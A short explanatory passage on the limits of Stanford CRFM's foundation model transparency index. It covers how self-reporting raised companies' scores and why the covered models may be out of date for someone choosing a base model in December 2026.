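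The transparency index measures openness, so a company could score well by publishing a full account of a poor model. Scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into reporting. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) reports that the seven companies that wrote their own reports for the index scored considerably higher than the six whose reports the researchers compiled. The models the index covers, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, now have successors. An app maker choosing a base model in December 2026 can use the index to see which companies have tended to answer questions, but will have to ask developers about their current models.
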